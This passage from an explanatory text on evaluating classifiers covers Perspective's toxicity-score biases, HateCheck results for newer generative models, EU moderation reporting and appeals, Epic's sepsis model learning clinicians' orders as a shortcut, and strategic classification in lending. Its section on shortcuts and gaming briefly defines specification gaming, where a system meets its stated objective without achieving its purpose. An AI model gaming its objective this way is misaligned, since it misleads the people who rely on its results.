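Perspective had similar trouble with mock insults and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. A classifier that processes only the words can easily score polite racism as less toxic than affectionate insults between friends. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and found that a significant number of their accounts received higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists.

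### HateCheck and the newer models

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, tests a classifier's abilities separately, using 3,728 short cases in 29 groups. Some check whether the classifier recognises a threat or a misspelled slur, and others whether it leaves alone a reclaimed slur or a quotation the writer condemns. Most cases mention one of seven targets: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

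The overall score can be misleading. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) reports that 2,563 of the cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would get 69% right. The separate tests are more informative. In 2021, they showed that fine-tuned BERT classifiers made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

Generative models did not immediately solve these problems. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three older models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5. They wrongly flagged 77% to 94% of the cases that quoted hate speech to condemn it. On reclaimed slurs, the error rate was 71% for Llama-3 and 48% for Flan-T5.

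Newer models do much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four generative models from Chinese developers in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 95%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 cases (about 16%) that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The prompts differed from those in the 2025 study, and some of the improvement may come from models having seen HateCheck, which has been public for years.

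The gap for women remained in some models. Wang and Song filled each of 325 hateful sentence templates with each of the seven groups. For each template, they compared a model's errors on the version about women with its average error on the other six versions. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed the versions about women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The difference was 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax missed only two hateful statements about women in total.

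The models' explanations suggest a reason for these errors. Hy4 classified a statement that the speaker can't stand "women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same statement about trans people hate speech. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed the version about women. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but the contrast fits the pattern of errors.

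Giving the models HateCheck's written definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly help. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of the model's explanations cited the omission. A platform that writes its policy into a prompt can therefore lose protection the model previously provided without gaining the protection the policy specifies.

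HateCheck's labels are also open to dispute. All four models made the same error on 26 cases, and 24 of these contained abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such abuse as not hateful. The errors arguably reflect a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark's, not a failure to interpret the sentences.

Fine-tuned encoders are still competitive. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with published results for existing detectors on about 7,800 machine-written texts with human labels. GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.865, and TweetHate, an encoder fine-tuned on tweets, had 0.864. GPT-5-mini's score varied widely with the group the text was about. It was 0.959 for texts about Christians, 0.761 for texts about Black people and 0.754 for texts about Asians.

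Dialect is harder to test with templates, and the recent evidence is less direct. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), earlier studies found that systems for detecting harmful content still flag African American English disproportionately. They also found that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automated filters remove it. Reward models, which developers use to train language models to give the answers people prefer, were on average 4% less accurate on text in the dialect. Replacing an encoder with a generative model does not solve the problem if the generative model learned from filtered text.

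### The rise and closure of Perspective

Perspective launched in 2017, when platforms were under growing pressure to deal with abuse. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, and eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times, Vox Media and other publishers used it in their comment systems, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day.

Perspective also became the standard way for researchers to measure toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it or used it as a baseline. Another 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate such models. The remaining 18 were critiques.

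Some researchers made claims that Perspective could not support, because they used its toxicity scores to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without acknowledging the difference. When Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Comparisons between languages were also risky. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

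Even a correct score was easy to misread. Jigsaw scaled the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and researchers often counted any comment above a threshold such as 0.7 as toxic. Suppose a comment that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic in that collection. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds are 19 times lower, so the same score means a chance of about 11%. Researchers who ignored this difference could greatly overestimate how much toxicity there was.

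Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings used to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

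Retraining a moderation tool is sensible because slurs and coded language change, and some users alter their spelling to avoid detection. But unannounced changes are a serious problem when researchers use the tool to measure language models. A researcher who compared one model's score from one year with another model's score from the next could have credited a developer with progress when Jigsaw's retraining had caused the difference.

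Perspective will stop working on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and says it will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but nobody will be able to use it to score new text or rerun old studies.

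The alternatives have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open model, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its developers warn that it treats profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service under a name that always points to the latest model, so its scores can also change without notice. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which developers can run themselves, accept a written policy as part of the prompt. Each platform can therefore use its own definition, but someone still has to write it well and track revisions. *Discourse Google Perspective API* advises users of the forum software Discourse to switch to general language models.

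Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective may look worse than its competitors partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, while critics have much less evidence about closed systems.

### When one tool labels, filters and grades

The more serious problem arose when researchers and developers used Perspective at several stages of building a language model.

1. A developer scores a collection of web text with Perspective and discards whatever it flags. If it flags too much African American English or writing by gay people, the new model sees less of both.
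2. Researchers use Perspective's scores as labels to train other toxicity classifiers, which learn its mistakes.
3. They use Perspective again to grade the finished classifiers and language models.

At the last stage, when a new classifier is graded on its agreement with Perspective, it scores higher for copying Perspective's mistakes than for correcting them. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless comments in a dialect. A new classifier that flags the same 30 agrees with Perspective on all 100, while a better one that flags none agrees on only 70, so a developer who trusts the score will reject the better one. Isley and colleagues' biased admissions labels likewise gave the worse models higher scores.

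Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Hartmann and colleagues have not measured how much bias the whole cycle added. They rely on studies of the separate stages, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

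A generative model can take Perspective's place in the same cycle. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label nearly all the new texts on which they tested hate-speech detectors. They reduced the risk by checking 900 texts by hand, and found that the labels matched a human's in 87.6% of cases. Most of the disagreements were harmless texts that GPT-5-mini had labelled hateful, so a detector with the same tendency would have scored better than it should have.

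### What platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. They must also submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database for each restriction they impose on a user's content or account. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines these reports for the eight largest social platforms, which filed 630 million statements of reasons in six months.

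The figures cover images, videos and accounts as well as text, so they do not isolate the performance of language-model classifiers. These are some of the platforms' own results:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
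| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is as unhelpful a measure here as it was for the clinic's inbox. Facebook reported 100% accuracy after rounding, although its systems missed almost half of the content that broke its rules. YouTube's figures would mean that its software caught only 15 of every 10,000 violating items. This rate is so low that YouTube may have measured something different from other platforms, but its accuracy would look excellent either way.

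The measured precision of automated moderation depends on who decides which removals are correct. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. A reviewer who applies the same rule as the classifier and misunderstands a dialect in the same way would confirm a wrong removal.

The reports are also inconsistent. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the public database contained only 169 million. Facebook and Instagram reported a lot of automated moderation but did not mark any statement of reasons as fully automated. They were the only platforms to give accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. The rules do not require figures by dialect or by the group a post discusses, so even a fully compliant report would not show the biases that Sap and colleagues found.

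### What successful appeals reveal

Users can appeal a decision through the platform's own complaints system. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed this way, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes. These include complaints to shopping sites, some of which reversed more than 90% of the decisions appealed. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

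Reversal rates on appeal don't measure the error rate for all removals, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform is wrong. TikTok decided about 15.4 million complaints and reversed some 7.1 million decisions, nearly half of the complaints but equal to less than 3% of the 259 million actions it reported. The true share of mistaken actions could be considerably higher than 3%, since many people whose posts are removed never complain.

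YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok, or that its reviewers are less willing to admit them. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered clearly unfounded, which might discourage some users with good cases from complaining.

Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body, though very few do. Of the 7,770 disputes decided in the second half of 2025, 85.5% went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, decides in the user's favour by default when a platform fails to supply the disputed content, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) records a large number of such decisions. A default decision doesn't show that the post was harmless, so the 85.5% may overstate how often platforms misjudged content.

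The cases that reviewers could examine are more useful. Glismann (2026) reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that the centre judged more than 1,700 platform decisions wrong. According to Courthouse News, platforms both left up hateful posts and deleted legitimate ones. However, not all of the decisions came from software, and the people who appealed are not a random sample of users.

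Appeals also give the disputed label a firmer basis than a crowd-worker's general impression. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions on their own terms rather than the law. An outside reviewer can check whether a removal followed the announced rule, even if people disagree about the rule. Meta avoided a fine by promising to make reporting and complaints easier on Facebook and Instagram. But Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that wrongful account suspensions remain unresolved.

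### The case for automation

Large platforms could not moderate by hand at anywhere near their present scale. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Checking every automated removal would have given each of those moderators about 200 more items to review every working day.

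That calculation greatly understates the work because it counts only the posts TikTok removed. Without software, moderators would first have to find those posts. If one upload in 50 broke the rules, each moderator would have to review roughly 10,000 uploads a day. TikTok has cut its EU moderators by about 41% since October 2024. It could afford to hire some back, but even doubling the present number would not make full human review possible.

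Speed matters just as much, because a classifier can stop a threat before its target reads it, whereas a moderator who reaches the post the next day can only limit further harm. Reliable automatic removal also means that moderators watch fewer videos of killings or child abuse, which harm the people who review them for a living.

Human moderators can also misread a dialect, for the same reasons as annotators, and two moderators may treat the same post differently. A developer can run thousands of test sentences through a classifier, find a bias and correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with a workforce. Removing less content can also harm people, because abuse drives some of them out of public discussion. Perspective missed a lot of hate against the same groups whose harmless posts it flagged.

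These arguments are very strong for posts on which almost everyone agrees, such as the threat on the invented forum. They are weaker for the joke and the coded insult, where the classifier would quickly enforce the outsiders' reading across an enormous number of posts. The forum could remove the threat automatically and, if it had enough moderators who know the community, send them the disputed comments.

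To do this, the forum would need a score that identifies disputed comments, and a model's confidence does not always do so reliably. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM's stated confidence separated its correct answers from its errors well, with an AUC of 0.925, but 84% of MiniMax's errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. A model can also be very confident about a majority label that a minority of annotators rejected.

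Hartmann and colleagues recommend scores that reflect how much people agree, and records of which groups disagreed. On the invented forum, such a record would show that both insiders had rejected the majority's reading of the joke and of the insult. But the forum would have to store personal information about its annotators, and a leak may do the most harm to the people whose votes most need recording.

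## Shortcuts and gaming

Even when nobody disputes the labels, a model can go wrong by predicting them from evidence that is useless for the decision. Suppose a hospital wants early warning of serious infections. A patient whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics is more likely than most to have one, so a model can do well by checking for the order. Its prediction will often be right, but the doctor who placed the order will learn nothing from it.

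Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data without bearing on the target. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) defines a shortcut a little differently, as a learned rule not expected to hold when the data change slightly. The antibiotic order doesn't quite fit that definition, because it may predict infection in every hospital in the country. It is a shortcut only because the hospital wants to find patients its doctors have missed.

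### Who is gaming what

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" when a system scores well on its stated objective without achieving what the objective was meant to secure. People also talk of gaming when hospital managers improve the figures that a regulator or insurer rewards without improving care, or when a borrower changes her habits to raise her credit score and get a loan. The managers and the borrower act deliberately, whereas a shortcut results from a training procedure that adjusts weights to reduce prediction error, and nobody intends it.

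"Gaming" is a reasonable description of training, which exploits whatever reduces the loss, but a misleading one of the finished classifier, which has no aims. If a lender stops counting savings, a borrower who had been moving money between accounts will look for another way to raise her score. A trained classifier's weights are fixed, so it gives the same record the same score whatever anyone rewards. But if the developers delete antibiotic orders from the data and train the model again, the new weights may well rely on some other trace of the doctor's suspicion, such as a blood test. Keeping a scoring rule secret may therefore slow the borrower down, but it does not stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut.

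Models easily learn to rely on clinicians' judgements. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that minimising average error does not separate signs of illness from signs that a clinician has noticed it. Neural networks also tend to favour simple features, sometimes over complex ones that predict better. A clinician's order is a simple feature that sums up a complicated judgement, including impressions that the rest of the record captures poorly. Yang and colleagues cite research, covering about 42.9 million hospitalisations, on models that used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. These models had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, yet they came close to the published performance of models that used the full record.

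### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model was a logistic regression that used structured entries in the patient's record, including antibiotics, and did not process text. It updated its score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes.

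The label used to train Epic's sepsis prediction tool already contained clinicians' judgement. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the tool at the University of Michigan, explained in the university IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

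Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. Michigan researchers tested the tool on 38,455 hospitalisations, using a different definition of sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The tool raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) were both flagged by the tool and not promptly given antibiotics by clinicians. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later found a similar pooled AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

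A poor result at a new hospital can have many causes, so the 2021 study could not establish what the tool relied on. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this more directly. They took 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and recalculated the tool's performance using only the scores it had produced before certain events:

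| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs of treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before any of these orders, patients the tool flagged were about as likely to have sepsis as patients overall, so an alert gave staff no useful information.

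The AUC also depended on which clinical order was used as the cutoff. It was 0.53 using only scores from before a blood culture and 0.61 using scores from before fluids. This difference would be expected if the tool's scores reflected clinicians' suspicion, since clinicians may order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

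Another possible explanation is that the record contains less of everything early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. When they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By rough subtraction, the difficulty of early prediction could account for 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, and reliance on orders for only the other 0.06.

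The 0.47 probably doesn't mean that the tool ranked patients backwards, either. The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cutoff. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, and often had an order even earlier, whereas those without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours. Patients without sepsis who never had one of the four orders therefore had far more scores counted, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. The study is still good evidence that the tool gave little early warning, but weaker evidence that all of its apparent skill came from doctors.

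Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it benefited patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Both claims could be true. An alert that arrives after the first blood test might still help patients get antibiotics sooner, but only as a reminder to clinicians.

### The second version

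Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals train it on their own patients. Its label is now based on Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, instead of billing codes. But the inputs still include medication administration and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the new model could in principle use the same shortcut.

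The updated sepsis model seems to rely very little on clinicians' orders for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 visits at four American health systems. For predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It was only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before the first of those orders. The 0.80 was at Michigan, where the old version had done no better than chance in Kamran and colleagues' test. A list of a model's inputs is therefore not enough to show whether it depends on a shortcut.

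The new label also has a weakness, because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as a non-case, so flagging that patient would count as an error. The Sepsis-3 onset can also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that onset. Lead time over the first order is a more useful measure, and for the cases the new version detected, its median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems.

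False alarms remain common. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26%. The study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the tool gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### Shortcuts in clinical notes

Clinical notes give a model even more evidence of clinicians' judgement, because clinicians write down what they suspect and plan. This made planned chemotherapy visits easy for NYUTron to predict. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on the language of intensive-care notes, describes how staff write about comfort care, limits on treatment and family meetings after they have concluded that a patient is likely to die. A model that detects these phrases may predict death very accurately without finding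 anyone whose death could still be prevented.

Some apparent shortcuts are leakage, where the model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of predicting death during a hospital stay from that stay's diagnostic code for brain death, which hospitals finalise only after discharge. A developer can catch this by checking timestamps. A note of "possible sepsis" written at noon passes the same check for a prediction at one o'clock, so Yang and colleagues treat dependence on clinicians' judgement as a separate problem.

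Whether a feature counts as a shortcut can depend on when the classifier is used. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* describes a classifier for children's respiratory illnesses at an Indian hospital. The developers replaced diagnostic words with a neutral marker, but the model still relied heavily on the chest examination field, which contained phrases such as "wheeze present", so they removed the whole field. That is sensible for a tool that advises staff before anyone examines the child, but a tool that helps the doctor after the examination should use evidence such as a wheeze.

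Other cues have no medical meaning at all. If a ward that cares for dying patients used its own template with an unusual row of dashes, an encoder could learn to associate the dashes with death. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried to stop encoders from using templates, separators and boilerplate in this way. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each token's list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands.
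2. A language model looks at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and judges whether it reflects clinical content or an artefact such as formatting.
3. During fine-tuning, the system subtracts the artefact features and leaves everything else in place. If h is a token's list of numbers, the corrected list is h − Σ zⱼwⱼ, where zⱼ is the strength of artefact j and wⱼ is its direction.

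Mu and Chen tested this by predicting deaths within 30 days of discharge, of which there were roughly 1,830, from 49,832 discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from the Boston hospital mentioned earlier. The encoders did better with the method than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the artefacts were evidently unnecessary. The method is mainly meant to keep predictions reliable when documentation habits change, and an improvement on notes from the same collection is weaker evidence that it does so.

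There is even less evidence about copied text. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) presents a tool for removing templated and copied passages from notes. It suggests that removing them may make models more robust, but leaves testing this to later work. For now, traces of decisions already made look like the more serious problem, because they are much more closely tied to the outcomes that hospitals want to predict.

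### Institutions that improve the number

If an institution changes the records themselves, even a model without shortcuts will produce the wrong answer. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case from Colombia that Camacho and Conover documented in 2011. A rule based on household information determined who was eligible for a public programme. After local officials learned how the rule worked, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Households may have been responsible for some of it, since there were anecdotes of people hiding assets and even "borrowing and lending children". A language-model classifier that read caseworkers' notes would be open to the same manipulation.

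Payment can shape medical records in a similar way. Where an insurer pays more for sicker patients, a health plan can raise its income by recording more diagnoses for the same people. Epic's original sepsis label was exposed to this pressure because it relied on billing codes, which exist to support claims for payment. Singh noted that billing differs between hospitals and between services within them. These differences don't prove manipulation, but a model trained on the codes will learn them along with differences in illness.

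Quality measures add another incentive. Kamran and colleagues note that a federal measure encourages American hospitals to treat sepsis early. The measure works as intended if patients get effective treatment sooner. But if staff order lactate tests for almost everyone to be safe, the hospital's figures may improve with little benefit to patients, and a test order will become a weaker sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

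The invented clinic could have this problem with its inbox. Suppose its managers are judged on the share of urgent messages that get a reply within an hour. They can raise that share by hiring another nurse or by encouraging staff to label fewer messages urgent. Relabelling is cheaper, and if the clinic later retrains its classifier on those labels, the classifier will learn the managers' stricter idea of urgency.

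### People who change their own scores

Individuals respond to scoring rules too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of this behaviour. In its opening example, children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

In one model of gaming, an institution publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected person will change only if the cost is below 2. The institution knows this and looks for the classifier whose decisions, after everyone has responded, are most often correct for people's original features.

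In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants, ten at each whole-number score from 45 to 54. Everyone with a score of 50 or more would repay, and nobody else would. Applicants can raise their scores for $100 per point, but this doesn't make them more likely to repay. Getting the loan is worth $250 to each applicant, so no one will pay for more than two points.

| Lender's rule | Who pays for a higher score | Bad borrowers approved | Total spent by applicants |
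|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at 50, nobody responds | Nobody | 0 | $0 |
| Approve at 50, applicants respond | Those at 48 and 49 | 20 | $3,000 |
| Approve at 52, applicants respond | Those at 50 and 51 | 0 | $3,000 |

Raising the threshold makes every decision correct again, but good borrowers have to spend $3,000 to get loans they should have received anyway. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes the same point with a threshold that rises from 50 to 52. The result is worse if some people find it harder to change their scores. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) adds this possibility to the model. If a point cost one group $300, its members would never buy any, and the lender would reject everyone in that group with a score of 50 or 51, even though they would repay.

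The standard model assumes that people know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead assumes that they estimate it from examples, which is closer to what borrowers do when they trade tips about credit scores. Hardt and colleagues observe that keeping a rule secret offers limited protection, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

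### When a better score reflects real improvement

The invented lender's applicants changed only their scores, but people who want a better score often do something useful, such as paying off a debt. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) therefore argues against treating every response to a classifier as gaming.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement causally. A response is gaming if it changes the prediction but not the target, and improvement if it also makes the target better. Suppose a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise an applicant's score without raising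 their skill. The company's data can fit either explanation. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind, so better prediction alone is not enough.

Repeated assessment can encourage real improvement over gaming, because an improvement may last while a trick has to be repeated. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), the long-term cost of improving by one unit is (1 − βγ)c⁺, where c⁺ is the immediate cost, and β and γ reflect how much people value the future and how much of the improvement lasts. If improvement costs $100 a point and gaming costs $40, nobody will choose to improve for a single assessment. If βγ is 0.7, the long-term cost of improvement falls to $30, and a suitable series of assessments might make improvement the better choice.

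A change in wording can also be neither gaming nor improvement. Suppose a patient learns that the clinic responds quickly to messages about chest pain. If he mentions pain that he doesn't have, he is gaming the classifier. If he has chest pain and used to leave it until the last line, putting it first gives the classifier better information but doesn't change his health.

The best field evidence on gaming comes from an experiment in Kenya, where Björkegren and colleagues gave 1,557 people an app that recorded how they used their phones. They offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income, and rewarded others for appearing to have other traits, such as intelligence. When participants learned how the rules worked, the performance of standard models fell by an average of 23%. The researchers had also measured how hard each behaviour was to change.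 For instance, people could easily send more texts but had less control over incoming calls. The performance of a model that accounted for this difficulty fell by only about 8%. Wording is usually easy to change, so classifiers that use what applicants or patients write about themselves may be more vulnerable to gaming than these models were.

In moderation, the main drawback of changing a post to get past a classifier is that the post may no longer do what its writer wanted. Hardt and colleagues describe a spammer who removes a link to malicious software, which gets the message through but defeats its purpose. Their classifier, which took such drawbacks into account, beat a standard one on review spam from a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming. Someone who disguises abuse to get past a filter also risks confusing its readers, although a group that shares a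 code avoids most of that risk. On the invented forum, insiders might reword their friendly joke so the classifier doesn't remove it. That would also be gaming in the technical sense, but it would make the decision more accurate.

### Tests for shortcuts

The simplest test for a shortcut is to remove the suspicious input, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. But other inputs may carry the same information. A doctor who suspects sepsis might order a lactate test and also ask a nurse to take the patient's temperature more often, so the frequency of the readings would still reflect the suspicion after the orders were removed. Similarly, models could often still predict an applicant's gender from redacted university applications. A small drop in performance may therefore mean only that the input has substitutes. A large drop doesn't prove that the input was a shortcut either,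 since it may have contained real evidence of illness.

Moving the prediction time, as Kamran and colleagues did, avoids guessing which input is responsible. But the first order is only a stand-in for the first suspicion. A doctor may have worried for an hour before ordering anything, and a routine screening order may not reflect any worry. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several stand-ins. They also warn against treating the drop in performance as a measure of the clinicians' contribution, because an earlier cutoff changes which patients and how much data the test includes.

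For clinical notes, *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends repeating the analysis twice, once without the last 24 hours of each stay and once without the last 48. This removes many references to decisions already made, but it also discards the period when a dying patient's notes are most likely to contain a meaningful warning, so a model that fails this test may still have been useful.

Contrast examples, like the paired applications in the admissions study, change only the suspected cue. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), researchers trained models on chest X-rays with added watermarks that matched the diagnoses. One ordinary image model had an AUC of 0.992 when the watermarks in the test images agreed with the diagnoses, and 0.012 when they were reversed. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* plants word patterns in a text classifier's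 training data, confirms that the classifier has learned them, and then checks whether tools that highlight influential words can find them.

Contrast tests can miss cues that nobody thought to change. Clinical notes are also hard to edit convincingly. If a tester deletes an antibiotic order but leaves a sentence about how the patient responded to the drug, the classifier can still use that sentence, and the note no longer resembles one a clinician would write.

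None of these tests can establish that a model recognised a patient's decline before the staff did. To test this, Yang and colleagues propose that experts review the record as it stood at a given time, without knowing what happened next. For example, the experts might use only what was available by 6 a.m. on the third day after pancreatic surgery to judge whether the patient was already recovering poorly. This takes a lot of expert time, so a hospital would probably do it only for a sample of patients. Moving the prediction time is the better first test, because it needs only saved scores, recorded outcomes and reliable timestamps.

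## Outcomes recorded only for the people selected

Tests for shortcuts compare a classifier's scores with later outcomes, so they depend on someone recording the outcome whatever the score was. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient developed sepsis, but a lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it, so its records don't include repayment outcomes for the people it refused. Lenders are now training language-model methods on these records.

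### Language models in lending

*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) traces the use of BERT in predicting loan defaults to 2021, when one team applied it to loan officers' written assessments. Kriebel and Stitz (2022) then found that even short descriptions of borrowers considerably improved the predictions.

Credit bureau records consist mostly of codes and numbers. In *LendNova*, Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues (2026) rewrote the records of about a million Canadians as plain English "credit stories". They used one copy of FinBERT, an encoder pretrained on financial text, for accounts, another for credit applications and a third for debts in collection. They then combined the embeddings to predict serious trouble with a new credit card within 18 months. The AUC was 3.63% lower than that of the bureau's own credit score, which had an AUC of about 0.8.

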